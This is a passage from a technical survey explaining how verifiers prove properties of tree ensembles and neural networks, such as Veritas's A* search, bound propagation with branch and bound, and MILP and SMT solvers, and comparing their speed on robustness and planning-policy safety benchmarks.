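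The search builds output configurations one leaf at a time. A state consists of one leaf from each of the first $m$ trees, chosen so that their boxes all overlap, and the intersection of those boxes. To extend a state, Veritas creates a new state for each leaf of the next tree whose box overlaps this intersection. A state that contains a leaf from every tree is a complete output configuration.

Each state $s$ has a score

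$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s).$$

Here $g(s)$ is the sum of the leaf values already in the list, and $h(s)$ estimates what the remaining trees can add. To compute $h(s)$, Veritas takes the highest value among the leaves of each remaining tree that overlap the state's box, and sums these values. It keeps all states that it has not yet extended in an open list, and at every step it extends the one with the highest $f$. This is A*, a standard algorithm for finding best paths, applied to lists of leaves.

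On the loan model, the search starts with the empty list, for which $g$ is 0 and $h$ is 6.

| Step | State it extends | New states, with $f$ in brackets | Highest $f$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty list | income below 30 (−2); income 30 or more (6) | 6 |
| 2 | income 30 or more | leaf A, income 30 to below 50 (1); leaf B, income 50 or more (2); leaf C, income 30 or more (2) | 2 |
| 3 | leaf B, income 50 or more | income 60 or more (2, complete); income 50 to below 60 (−3, complete) | 2 |

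The score drops from 6 to 2 in the second step. Adding leaf A contributes +3 but limits income to below 50, so the only leaf still reachable in tree 3 is the one worth −3. That state scores 1 + 3 − 3 = 1. The states with leaves B and C lack the +3 but can still reach the +2, so they score 2. In the third step, the search completes a configuration worth 2, which covers, for example, an applicant aged 30 with an income of 70. Nothing else on the open list scores higher, so 2 is the maximum. The search has built only two of the seven configurations.

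### Why the upper bound is valid

The proof depends on $h$ never being too low. In any complete configuration that extends a state $s$, the leaf from each remaining tree must overlap the box of $s$, so Veritas included that leaf when it took the maximum for that tree. The true remaining value therefore can't exceed $h(s)$. It can be smaller, because the best leaves of two remaining trees each overlap the state's box but may not overlap each other. The starting value of 6 is too high for this reason.

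Every configuration that the search has not yet completed extends some state on the open list, and its output can't exceed that state's $f$. The highest $f$ on the open list is therefore an upper bound on the ensemble's output, whenever the user stops the search. Extending a state only shrinks its box and reduces the choice of leaves, so the bound never rises. A complete state has an $h$ of zero, so its $f$ is an actual output of the ensemble. When a complete state has the highest $f$ on the list, that output is the exact maximum.

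Many proofs don't need the search to get that far. Once the upper bound for a refused applicant drops below zero, no input in the ball can lead to approval, and searching further would only determine how far below zero the highest score is.

Veritas can find a robustness radius with the same binary search as MERGE. If the upper bound proves a ball safe, Veritas tries a larger one; otherwise, it tries a smaller one. A ball that it fails to prove safe in time counts as unsafe, so the reported radius may be too small but never too large.

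### Finding a concrete input early

Ordinary A* spreads its effort over many partial states and may take a long time to complete any of them. To get an actual input sooner, Devos and colleagues also run a relaxed search that multiplies $h$ by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_w(s) = g(s) + w\,h(s).$$

A lower weight makes the search rely more on the leaf values it already has and less on the estimated contribution of the remaining trees, so it tends to go deeper. With $w = 0.2$, the loan search again starts with an income of 30 or more, but then chooses leaf A, whose relaxed score is 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, over leaves B and C, which score 0.4. One more step completes a configuration with a value of +1, which contains an applicant aged 35 with an income of 40.

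The result is a real input with an output of 1, so the maximum is at least 1, although this input isn't optimal. Together with the upper bound of 2, this places the maximum between 1 and 2. The applicant is also a counterexample to any claim that the bank refuses everyone. MERGE can't produce such an input until it has merged all the trees.

After each result, Veritas can raise $w$ and continue with the same open list. If no leaf value is negative, the true maximum is at most the value found divided by $w$. Adding a constant to each tree can make all its values non-negative, but the guarantee then applies to the shifted total. In practice, Devos and colleagues use the relaxed search mainly to find inputs quickly, because the upper bounds from ordinary A* tend to improve faster. Their later version selects among all states whose score is within a fixed tolerance of the best, for instance by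 taking the deepest one, so the solution it finds is at most that tolerance below the optimum.

### Constraints make the search smaller

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the model could approve someone aged 40 or older with an income below 60. Before the search starts, Veritas removes every leaf that no such applicant can reach. Tree 2 keeps only leaf C, worth −1, and tree 3 keeps only the leaf worth −3. Tree 1 keeps both leaves, with a maximum of +1. The starting bound is 1 − 1 − 3 = −3, so Veritas can prove that the model refuses everyone in the region without extending any states. The bound is also exact, since the applicant aged 45 with an income of 35 scores −3.

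Some constraints can't be expressed as a box. For example, if a model codes a category as several yes-or-no features, exactly one of them should be "yes", and Veritas has to check this as it builds each state. The check must reject any state that no allowed input fits, along with everything that extends that state. A rejected state never enters the open list, so the search skips all the configurations below it.

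Devos and colleagues demonstrate this on a model of 100 trees that predicts a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. They limited how many words the search could add. For a video described by "epic" and "challenge", Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" raises the predicted number of views by almost five orders of magnitude. A robustness check would not cover this input, because it isn't close to the original in any ordinary sense. They also use Veritas to explore soccer models.

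For questions about two inputs, each state holds two lists of leaves, and the search extends them in turn. The score is the difference between the two $f$ values. To keep this difference from being too low, the estimate for the subtracted input uses the lowest reachable leaf value in each tree instead of the highest.

In the worst case, Veritas has to examine as many configurations as MERGE. Each step also has some overhead, because computing $h$ requires comparing the state's box with the leaves of all remaining trees. But the steps are small and are applied where the bound is weakest. To reach a combination of $m$ leaves, Veritas needs only the $m - 1$ shorter lists that lead to it, while MERGE must first list all smaller combinations in every group.

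### The 2021 robustness experiment

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MERGE and MILP on seven datasets. They trained boosted ensembles with XGBoost, using the same numbers of trees and depths as in the MERGE experiments. They ran each method on 100 to 900 examples per dataset to find the robustness radius under the L-infinity norm. MILP gives the exact radius, while the other two give lower bounds, which the table shows as a share of the exact radius. Times are averages per example.

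| Dataset | Trees | MILP, seconds | MERGE, share | MERGE, seconds | Veritas, share | Veritas, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 80 | 37.3 | 56.9% | 2.88 | 99.2% | 0.505 |
| f-mnist | 200 | 85.2 | 86.8% | 0.253 | 90.8% | 6.47 |
| higgs | 300 | 2,640 | 46.3% | 2.87 | 88.1% | 1.45 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 9.31 | 90.0% | 2.82 | 99.5% | 0.33 |
| mnist | 200 | 30.2 | 83.5% | 4.26 | 85.5% | 2.21 |
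| webspam | 100 | 36.2 | 68.5% | 1.17 | 94.7% | 1.34 |
| mnist2v6 | 1,000 | 0.66 | 91.7% | 0.0707 | 95.1% | 1.6 |

Veritas gave a better bound than MERGE on every dataset. The difference was largest on covtype (forest data) and higgs (particle-physics data), where MERGE guaranteed less than half of the true radius. On higgs, Veritas guaranteed 88.1% of the true radius in 1.45 seconds, while computing the exact radius took 44 minutes.

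MERGE was faster on three datasets, most clearly on f-mnist, which contains images of clothing. Its first level removes many impossible combinations with little computation, and if that is enough, the guidance in Veritas adds time without helping. But MERGE's running times varied far more. On covtype, their standard deviation was 32 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds for Veritas.

The model mnist2v6, which tells the digits 2 and 6 apart, is an exception. It has by far the most trees, yet MILP found the exact radius in 0.66 seconds, less than half the time Veritas needed for a lower bound. Devos and colleagues could not explain this. It is worth trying MILP on a new model before settling for an approximation.

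Over the whole experiment, Veritas took 2.7 hours and MILP took 114, which makes Veritas about 42 times faster. It is still about 15 times faster without the higgs model, whose 100 examples account for about 73 of the 114 hours. Speed determines which checks are feasible. Devos and colleagues estimate that running MILP on a training set of 100,000 examples would take between 11 and 2,890 days.

MILP solvers also report upper and lower bounds while they run, but these bounds stay loose until just before the end. Stopping each run once the lower bound reached 80% of the upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes of the 114 hours. Veritas came within 20% of the exact radius in 82% of cases.

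The experiment left out Silva and VoTE because they check robustness at a fixed distance and don't search for the radius. It also measured only local robustness under the L-infinity norm, where the input region is small and many leaves can be discarded before the search starts. This early pruning isn't available when a question covers every possible input.

### More than two classes

The search described so far follows a single score, but a model may choose among several classes. Verifiers used to compare two classes at a time. For each pair, they built an ensemble that outputs the score of one class minus the score of the other, and checked whether this difference could be positive.

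This one-versus-other reduction works for ordinary local robustness. The prediction changes as soon as any other class outscores the original one, so a verifier can check each class separately and keep the smallest radius. The reduction can fail for targeted questions, such as whether a small change could move an application from "review" to "approve". The target class must then outscore all the others on the same input, but separate comparisons can each find a different input.

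In their 2024 paper, Devos and colleagues give an example with three trees and three classes. A person aged 32 with a height of 175 and a body mass index of 20 gets scores of 15, 6 and 18. At a height of 201, the scores are 16, 20 and 8. The first class outscores the second at a height of 175 and the third at 201, so both comparisons succeed. Yet the model never predicts the first class, because that class outscores the second only at heights below 200 and the third only at heights of 200 or more.

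This can cause false alarms but not false proofs. If the target class never beats one of its rivals in the region, the model never predicts the target class there. The reduction leaves the question open only when the target class beats each rival somewhere in the region but the model predicts another class for every input found.

The multi-class version of Veritas searches for one input that satisfies all the comparisons together. With the target as class 0, it computes

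$$\max_x\ \Big[\,T_0(x) - \max_{c \neq 0} T_c(x)\Big],$$

and a positive result means that some input gets the target class. The search is the same as before, with a new estimate. For the target class, it adds the highest reachable value in each remaining tree, and for every rival it adds the lowest. It then subtracts the total of the strongest rival from that of the target. Each part errs in favour of the target, so the score can never be too low and the upper bound remains valid. Replacing the outer maximum with a minimum gives an ordinary robustness check in a single query: if even the minimum is positive, every input in the region keeps class 0.

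Devos and colleagues tested both approaches on seven datasets with boosted trees and random forests, using 136,000 targeted questions for each. On a synthetic dataset with two features, the old reduction left 1.8% of questions open for boosted trees and 5.3% for forests. On the other six, it left 7% to 30% open for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for forests. "Inconclusive", the label in the paper's table, is a fairer description of these results than "incorrect", which the paper also calls them. An attack did exist in many of these cases, and a user who assumed an attack in every open case would have been wrong on at most 21% of the questions for any dataset.

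The new method averaged about a second or less per question. For forests, this was similar to the old reduction and sometimes faster, because a forest uses the same trees for all its classes. For boosted models, it was usually much slower. These models have a separate set of trees for each class, and the new search must consider all the sets at once, while each pairwise comparison involves only two. On a letter dataset with 26 classes and 20 trees per class, that means 520 trees instead of 40. Some questions also took much longer than average. On the boosted digit model, the mean was 0.84 seconds and the standard deviation was almost 7. Devos and colleagues kept the models small so that timeouts would not confuse the comparison, with at most 20 trees per class for boosting and 40 trees in a forest. For larger models, the search can report upper and lower bounds when time runs out.

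## How neural network verifiers work

A tree verifier chooses leaves, and each choice gives it another box. A verifier for a ReLU network would instead have to choose whether each neuron is on (with a positive input) or off. The one-neuron loan model from the first section, whose neuron takes the input $\text{income} - 2\cdot\text{debt}$, shows why this is harder. For incomes from 30 to 50 and debts from 10 to 20, the input ranges from −10 to 30, so the neuron can be on or off. Choosing "on" leaves the applicants whose income is more than twice their debt. But the smallest box around these applicants is the same box as before, so a verifier that kept only boxes could not narrow the ranges by making this choice.

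*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks that control physical systems, calls a neuron unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. Each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* have 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of every output of the previous layer, so switching an early neuron on or off can change the input of every later one, whereas in a tree ensemble the value of a leaf doesn't depend on the other trees.

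Most current verifiers therefore compute one bound that holds for all cases and split the problem only where this bound is too loose, a method called bound propagation with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2026 use this method, including α,β-CROWN from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

### Replacing neurons with straight lines

Suppose a verifier has to prove that

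$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x$$

stays above −0.1 for every $x$ from −1 to 1. The property is true, since $f(x)$ is half the absolute value of $x$ and never falls below 0.

Interval arithmetic, the least computationally demanding method, passes a range of values through the network one operation at a time. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and $-0.5x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so their sum is at least −0.5. This bound is valid but too low to prove the property, because it combines a ReLU output of 0, which occurs only when $x$ is zero or negative, with a second term of −0.5, which occurs only when $x$ is 1.

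Linear bound propagation avoids this by placing each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. The standard version is CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which also covers smoother functions than ReLU. For an unstable neuron whose input $h$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the lines are

$$\alpha h \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(h)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(h-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

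Stable neurons are linear and need no approximation. In the example, the lower line gives $f(x) \ge (\alpha - 0.5)x$, which is never below $-|\alpha - 0.5|$. Slopes of $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ both give a bound of −0.5, no better than interval arithmetic. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, which proves the property.

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) find good slopes by gradient ascent, a method now called α-CROWN. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof stays sound even if the program stops before it reaches the best slope. Here, any slope between 0.4 and 0.6 is good enough.

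For a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. The verifier replaces each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative, so the result can only be too low. It then substitutes the weighted sums that feed these neurons, which expresses the bound in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until only the input features remain:

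$$F(x) \ge a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b.$$

The minimum over a box occurs where features with a positive coefficient take their lowest value and features with a negative coefficient take their highest. The verifier also needs the range $[l, u]$ of each neuron's input to draw the lines, which it can get by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output. A backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training.

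### Splitting until the bounds are tight enough

Often no choice of slopes is good enough, so the verifier has to divide the problem. It bounds each subproblem, drops those it can prove and splits the rest again. If it splits the example at $x = 0$, the function is $0.5x$ on the right and $-0.5x$ on the left. Both are linear and at least 0, so the proof succeeds without tuning. Interval arithmetic still fails on the right half, where it again combines 0 with −0.5. If it keeps halving the parts it can't prove, it needs five pieces in all.

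The verifier can split either inputs or neurons. Splitting an input cuts one feature's range in two, which leaves two boxes. One rule that Li and colleagues describe picks the feature with the largest $|a_i|(u_i - l_i)$, where $u_i$ and $l_i$ are the ends of its range, because that feature affects the current bound most. Splitting inputs suits problems with few features, but Xu and colleagues note that it doesn't scale to images, which have thousands.

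Splitting a neuron means fixing it as on in one subproblem and off in the other, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes. Once every unstable neuron is fixed, each subproblem is linear. In the example, the neuron's input is $x$ itself, so both kinds of split give the same result. But in general, a neuron split adds a slanted constraint such as "income is at least twice debt", which basic bound propagation can't use.

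Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by adding a multiple of the constraint to the bound. Suppose $x$ and $y$ each range from −1 to 1, the verifier has fixed a neuron with the input $x - y$ as on, and the current lower bound on the output is $x - y + 0.5$. Over the whole box, this can be as low as −1.5. But $x - y$ is never negative in this subproblem, so subtracting $\beta(x - y)$ with $\beta \ge 0$ can only lower the bound, which therefore stays valid:

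$$x - y + 0.5 \ \ge\ (1 - \beta)(x - y) + 0.5.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side is 0.5 everywhere. The program tunes $\beta$ by gradient ascent together with the slopes.

These multipliers also reveal combinations that no input can produce. One example is the pattern "off, off, on" from the section on complexity, which would need an income and a debt of at most 1 but a sum above 9. If each constraint gets the same multiplier $\beta$, they add

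$$\beta(\text{income} - 1) + \beta(\text{debt} - 1) + \beta(9 - \text{income} - \text{debt}) = 7\beta$$

to the bound. The features cancel, so the bound grows without limit as $\beta$ increases, and the verifier can drop the subproblem. Xu and colleagues' earlier method needed a linear programming solver to detect such conflicts, and without one it was not complete.

Because every subproblem needs the same matrix operations, a graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of them at once. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an older verifier that solves a linear program for each subproblem, using 100 properties of an image classifier. The older verifier averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches per property. With the same rule for choosing neurons, β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and about 510,000 branches, or roughly 5,000 times as many branches per second. (The figures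 for the older verifier come from its own authors, so different machines may explain part of this.)

Splitting can greatly increase the number of proofs. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, CROWN alone gave a verified accuracy of 15.8%. Branch and bound with β-CROWN raised this to 72.7% in an average of seven seconds per image, and attacks showed that the true figure was at most 73.2%. The gap between the verified accuracy and the upper limit from attacks was much wider on another digit network, where the two figures were 46.5% and 65%.

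Recent work mostly improves parts of this design. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) keeps the branch-and-bound loop of α,β-CROWN and replaces only the bound for each subproblem. For changes measured in the L2 norm, the new bound without splitting outperformed older verifiers that do split. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear constraints to shrink the region a subproblem covers. Vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, also combines tuned slopes with GPU-based branch and bound.

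### SMT solvers and MILP

*Reluplex* searches directly for a counterexample. It gives each neuron one variable for its input and another for its output, and uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. During the search, the values of these two variables may temporarily violate the ReLU function.

In the example, the solver looks for an input $p$ from −1 to 1 and an output $q \ge 0$ with $q - 0.5p \le -0.1$. The values $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ satisfy these constraints, but the ReLU of 1 is 1, not 0. Setting $q$ to 1 corrects this but violates the inequality. If such repairs keep failing, the solver splits on the neuron, checking its on and off cases separately. When the neuron is on, $q = p$ and $p \ge 0$, but the inequality requires $p \le -0.2$. When it is off, $q = 0$ and $p \le 0$, but the inequality requires $p \ge 0.2$. Neither case has a solution, so the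 property holds.

A general-purpose SMT solver may try every combination of cases. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that Reluplex delays its splits to avoid this, although it still takes exponential time in the worst case. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound.

Its successor, Marabou, now also uses bound propagation. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool runs a CROWN analysis whenever the search reaches a new state and immediately uses the tighter ranges. Marabou has also replaced the repair procedure with one that adds up how far the neurons are from obeying the ReLU function and tries to reduce this total to zero, at which point it has a counterexample. NeuralSAT, another SMT-style tool, combines bounds with conflict learning, recording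 combinations of splits that led to a contradiction so that the search doesn't try them again.

A MILP solver can also handle a network exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives each unstable neuron a binary variable $z$. In the example, the constraints for the neuron's output $q$ are

$$q \ge 0, \qquad q \ge x, \qquad q \le z, \qquad q \le x + 1 - z.$$

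Setting $z = 1$ forces $q = x$, and $z = 0$ forces $q = 0$. The solver first lets $z$ be a fraction, as in the tree encoding. Since $q$ must still be at least 0 and at least $x$, the lowest value of $q - 0.5x$ is 0, so the solver proves the property without branching. The tuned slope gave the same bound. In general, the best slopes give the same bound as this linear program if both methods use the same ranges for the neurons' inputs, and α-CROWN can do better by tightening those ranges too.

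Linear programs are slow for large networks and hard to run on GPUs. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses MILP after tightening the neuron ranges with its own bounds. Marabou has an optional MILP mode because MILP and SMT solvers can complement each other, as Wu and colleagues observe.

### Guarantees that hold only with high probability

The proofs described so far are deterministic, meaning that if the verifier is sound, no input in the region violates the property. Some certificates for neural networks give a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn a classifier into a new one that returns the class the original is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise is added to the input. They prove that this class stays the same within a certain L2 distance of the input, which depends on how often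 the original classifier predicts each class under noise. Computing these frequencies exactly is usually impractical, so the program estimates them from random samples. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, as *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

*BaB-prob* (2025) determines whether a random input satisfies the property with high probability, so some inputs may violate the property even when the answer is yes. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, have both probabilistic and deterministic modes, so a user needs to check which mode produced a result.

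### Comparison with tree search

Veritas and α,β-CROWN both use bounds to rule out many combinations at once. A network verifier such as α,β-CROWN approximates neurons with lines, while Veritas keeps the leaf values exact but doesn't require the leaves of the remaining trees to be compatible with each other. Interval arithmetic is loose for a similar reason, since it lets the two terms of $f(x)$ use different values of $x$. Veritas can use such a simple estimate because each leaf it chooses can narrow the box and rule out leaves in other trees.

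Veritas branches on the leaves of the next tree, so it needs at most 100 choices to complete a configuration for an ensemble of 100 trees. A network verifier must decide which neuron or feature to split next, and this decision can greatly affect its running time. In the *Beta-CROWN* experiment, switching to a rule that tries a few promising neuron splits with quick bounds and keeps the best reduced the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

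If time runs out, a network verifier can return a valid bound on the output, just as Veritas can. If the verifier is minimizing the output, this is the lowest of the subproblems' lower bounds. Veritas can also produce a concrete input during its search, while α,β-CROWN usually looks for counterexamples with a separate attack before it starts the proof.

That attack follows the network's gradient, and the verifier also uses gradients to tune $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gradients don't help with a tree ensemble, because its output is constant within each box. The gradient is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. The estimate in Veritas also has no slopes to tune.

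GPUs also suit network verification better than tree ensemble verification. Bound propagation applies the same matrix operations to every subproblem, whereas tree search compares each state's box with a different set of leaves. Veritas also extends only the most promising state at each step. A parallel version could extend several at once but might waste effort on states the original search would never have reached. Running times for the two kinds of verifier therefore depend on hardware as well as the models.

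## How far each kind of verifier scales

Most published verification times come from experiments on only one kind of model. The MILP method took 44 minutes per example for a boosted ensemble of 300 trees, and β-CROWN took 226 seconds per property for an image classifier. These times don't show which kind of model is easier to verify, because the models perform different tasks and the programs ran on different machines.

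### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a bank trains a boosted ensemble and a neural network on the same loan records and wants to know which it can verify faster. The two models should be about equally accurate, since any model is quick to verify if it is small enough. The bank should also verify the same property for both, because proving that a small change can't flip one applicant's decision is usually much easier than proving monotonicity for every possible applicant.

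Both kinds of verifier should also have the same time limit and hardware. Running both on CPUs favours tree verifiers, though, because GPUs speed up network verifiers far more.

Even then, comparing times can be misleading because they depend on whether the property holds. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but to prove the property it must rule out counterexamples in the whole region. An ensemble that violates the property may therefore look easier to verify than a network that satisfies it, only because the ensemble is the worse model.

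### Verifying a sequence of decisions

A 2024 study by Jain and colleagues comes closest to these conditions. It concerns policies, functions that choose an action in every state of an environment. One of its benchmarks, Beluga, is based on a logistics problem at Airbus. Transport planes deliver aircraft parts in one order, a factory needs them in another, and the policy can store parts on racks in the meantime. A state is unsafe if every rack is full. The policy is safe if it can never get from a permitted start to an unsafe state before reaching the goal.

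One query can't show whether a policy is safe, because an action may cause trouble only many steps later. Jain and colleagues use a method called policy predicate abstraction, which groups states by conditions such as "at least two racks are free". For each action and each pair of groups, a verifier checks whether the first group contains a state in which the policy picks that action and ends up in the second group. If so, the program draws an arrow from the first group to the second. The policy is safe if no chain of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one.

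A chain of arrows that leads to an unsafe state may be a false alarm. For example, the first arrow might end in a state with three free racks, while the second starts from a state in the same group with only two. If so, the program adds conditions to divide the groups more finely and tries again until it finds either a proof or a real path to an unsafe state.

This procedure works for any policy as long as some verifier can answer the question behind each arrow. It uses Marabou for neural policies and Veritas for tree ensembles.

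The multi-class version of Veritas accepts only boxes as constraints, but planning problems contain many conditions that link several variables. Jain and colleagues express such conditions as extra trees. Suppose $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the query requires $y = x + 1$. Three of the sixteen combinations satisfy this. For each of the other thirteen, the program adds a tree that subtracts a large penalty from the score of the action in question and contributes nothing elsewhere. If all scores lie between −5 and 5, a penalty of 10 is enough, because the penalised action can then score at most −5 and can't beat any other action. Veritas can search the enlarged ensemble as usual.

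The number of penalty trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition. For real-valued variables, the program uses the intervals between the ensemble's thresholds instead of single values, and the number of trees then also grows with the square of the number of thresholds. This works in the study because each condition involves few variables. A network verifier can take a linear condition directly, so the boxes that make trees easy to search become a disadvantage when the condition's boundary is not parallel to the axes.

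### The policies and the results

The benchmarks include Blocksworld, in which the policy stacks blocks, and Transport, in which a truck delivers packages. Another uses Turtlebot, a small robot that measures its distance to obstacles with laser sensors and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Researchers had previously checked whether its neural policies would ever drive the robot into a wall directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues check whether the robot would ever hit a wall that starts $K$ steps away.

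They trained the tree ensembles to imitate neural policies. For all tasks except Turtlebot, they ran the neural policy from 5,000 random starting states and recorded how it rated each action. They then fitted boosted trees and random forests to these ratings, with 5 to 30 trees and maximum depths of 4 to 15. They kept the boosted model and the forest that earned the highest reward in 10,000 simulated runs, after discarding any that reached an unsafe state. The Turtlebot model doesn't support simulated runs, so they used a million random sensor states instead and kept the ensembles that agreed with the neural policy most often.

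In almost all cases, the tree policies chose the same action as their teachers in close to 100% of states and reached the goal equally often. Beluga was the exception, where good imitations were sometimes hard to train.

Each verification run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. With one exception, the tree policies were faster to verify than their teacher networks, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases the program proved a tree policy safe, sometimes within seconds, while the run for its teacher hit the 12-hour limit. The exception was a boosted ensemble for Transport whose teacher had hidden layers of only 16 neurons.

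The Turtlebot results are less uniform. For a safe teacher, the verification time stayed constant as the wall moved further away, because the program kept finding the same small reason for safety. For an unsafe teacher, the time grew with $K$ for both the network and the boosted trees, while the random forests stayed quick to verify. The tree policies were safe even though this teacher was not, because they turned at the last step before the wall. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded it. The times for this teacher therefore compare a search for a crash, for the network, with a proof that none can happen, for the trees.

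### The same ensembles, verified another way

In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller (2026) reran the Veritas-based method on the benchmarks with whole-number variables and compared it with a new one. The new method represents sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no tests. It begins with all permitted starting states, computes every state the policy can reach in one step, and repeats this until it finds an unsafe state or no new states. The fastest version computes the policy's choices only for the states reached so far.

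Their limits were also 12 hours and 4 GB. The table shows some of their results in seconds, with a dash where a method exceeded a limit. "Costs" means the policy has access to each action's cost.

| Task | Ensemble | Trees | Depth limit | Veritas-based method | Symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs | boosted | 20 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 blocks, costs | boosted | 20 | 8 | 3,153 | 138 |
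| 6 blocks, costs | forest | 10 | 10 | 2,118 | 12 |
| 8 blocks, costs | forest | 5 | 6 | – | 10 |
| 8 blocks, no costs | boosted | 30 | 8 | 12,140 | 1,459 |
| 8 blocks, no costs | forest | 30 | 15 | – | – |
| Transport | boosted | 10 | 4 | 1,075 | 2 |
| Transport | forest | 20 | 15 | – | – |
| Beluga, largest | forest | 20 | 6 | 26 | 4 |

The Veritas-based method settled 26 of the 30 tree policies in the full set, and this version of symbolic search settled 27. Other versions, which compute the policy's choices for all states in advance, also settled the two large forests in the table, taking about an hour or more for each. The only policy still unsettled is a boosted ensemble of 20 trees for eight blocks.

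The number of trees predicts verification time poorly. The Veritas-based method failed on a forest of five trees but handled a boosted ensemble of 30 trees with the same number of blocks in about three and a half hours. Symbolic search settled the five-tree forest in ten seconds. The Veritas-based method had difficulty with that forest because of how it divided the problem into queries.

The ten-tree Transport ensemble is a similar case. Its size and task match the one exception in the 2024 study, where the network was faster to verify. The Veritas-based method took 18 minutes to show that this policy is unsafe, while symbolic search took two seconds. The network's apparent advantage in that case may therefore have depended on the verification method used.

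### How much of the gap is due to trees

The choice of solver could also explain some of the gap in favour of trees. Jain and colleagues verified the same tree policies with two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and Gurobi. Veritas was at least ten times faster than both, except on the smallest Blocksworld problems, where Gurobi kept up. Changing the solver can thus matter as much as the reported difference between trees and networks. For the networks, they used only Marabou on CPUs and did not try a GPU-based verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

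Another result in the study suggests that the solver isn't the whole explanation. Jain and colleagues also tested both kinds of policy with nuXmv, a general model checker designed for neither. On tree policies, nuXmv did about as well overall as the Veritas-based method, better on some benchmarks and worse on others, though it failed on Turtlebot. On neural policies, its only success was finding some unsafe paths in Transport.

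An ensemble that copies a trained network shows that trees can represent the policy, but not that they could have learned it without the network. The copies are also very small. On one Blocksworld problem, five trees of depth 4, with at most 80 leaves in total, replace a network whose hidden layers have 64 neurons each. The network may have been larger than the task required, and a smaller one might also have been faster to verify.

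The selection rules add to this. Jain and colleagues tried many ensemble sizes for each teacher network and broke ties in favour of shallower and fewer trees. They kept as teachers all network sizes whose reward came within 1% of the best, without choosing the smallest. A stricter comparison would use the smallest adequate model of each kind.

*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues) gives lower bounds on the number of states in its versions of the same benchmarks. Blocksworld with six blocks has at least $10^{10}$ states and Transport at least $10^{14}$, too many to check one by one. The lower bounds for the Beluga problems are much smaller, at $10^4$ to $10^6$. If the true numbers are close to these, a program could run the policy on every state and wouldn't need a verifier. The size of the models is a more serious limitation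 than the size of the environments, since 30 trees is far below the 60 to 1,000 in the robustness experiment with Veritas.

Putrich and colleagues also provide a test of whether trees are special. They train a third kind of model, the formula neural network, to imitate neural policies. Each of its hidden neurons is a logical formula, such as "both of these conditions hold", and outputs only true or false. They verify the models with Z3, a general-purpose solver, with a 24-hour limit. Z3 reached an answer for 5 of the 26 original neural policies, and for 12 or 16 of the 26 imitations, depending on how they were trained. In the two most extreme cases, verification time fell from 25 minutes to 35 seconds and from over six hours to 43 seconds.

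The gain from replacing a network with trees may therefore come largely from using yes-or-no tests instead of weighted sums, which other models can do as well. (The 5 out of 26 can't be set against the 26 out of 30 tree policies, because 17 of these 26 benchmarks involve trucks on icy or ordinary roads that don't occur in the tree experiments.)

Most of the settled formula networks were unsafe. Random simulation found unsafe runs for 18 of the 21 neural teachers whose verification ran out of time, so a developer could have rejected those 18 without a verifier. Imitation can also make a policy worse at reaching its goal, and a policy that never reaches the goal can still count as safe. Of the two training methods, the one that led to more settled cases produced some policies that reached the goal 50 to 70 percentage points less often than their teachers.

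All three studies come from Saarland University and use closely related benchmarks. The first also had partners at KU Leuven and elsewhere. Jain and colleagues present the advantage of trees as a hypothesis that needs much more work, and they limit it to problems small enough for full verification to be realistic. The results support the hypothesis reasonably well within that limit, but they don't show how a bank's model with hundreds of trees would compare with a network.

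### How time grows with an ensemble

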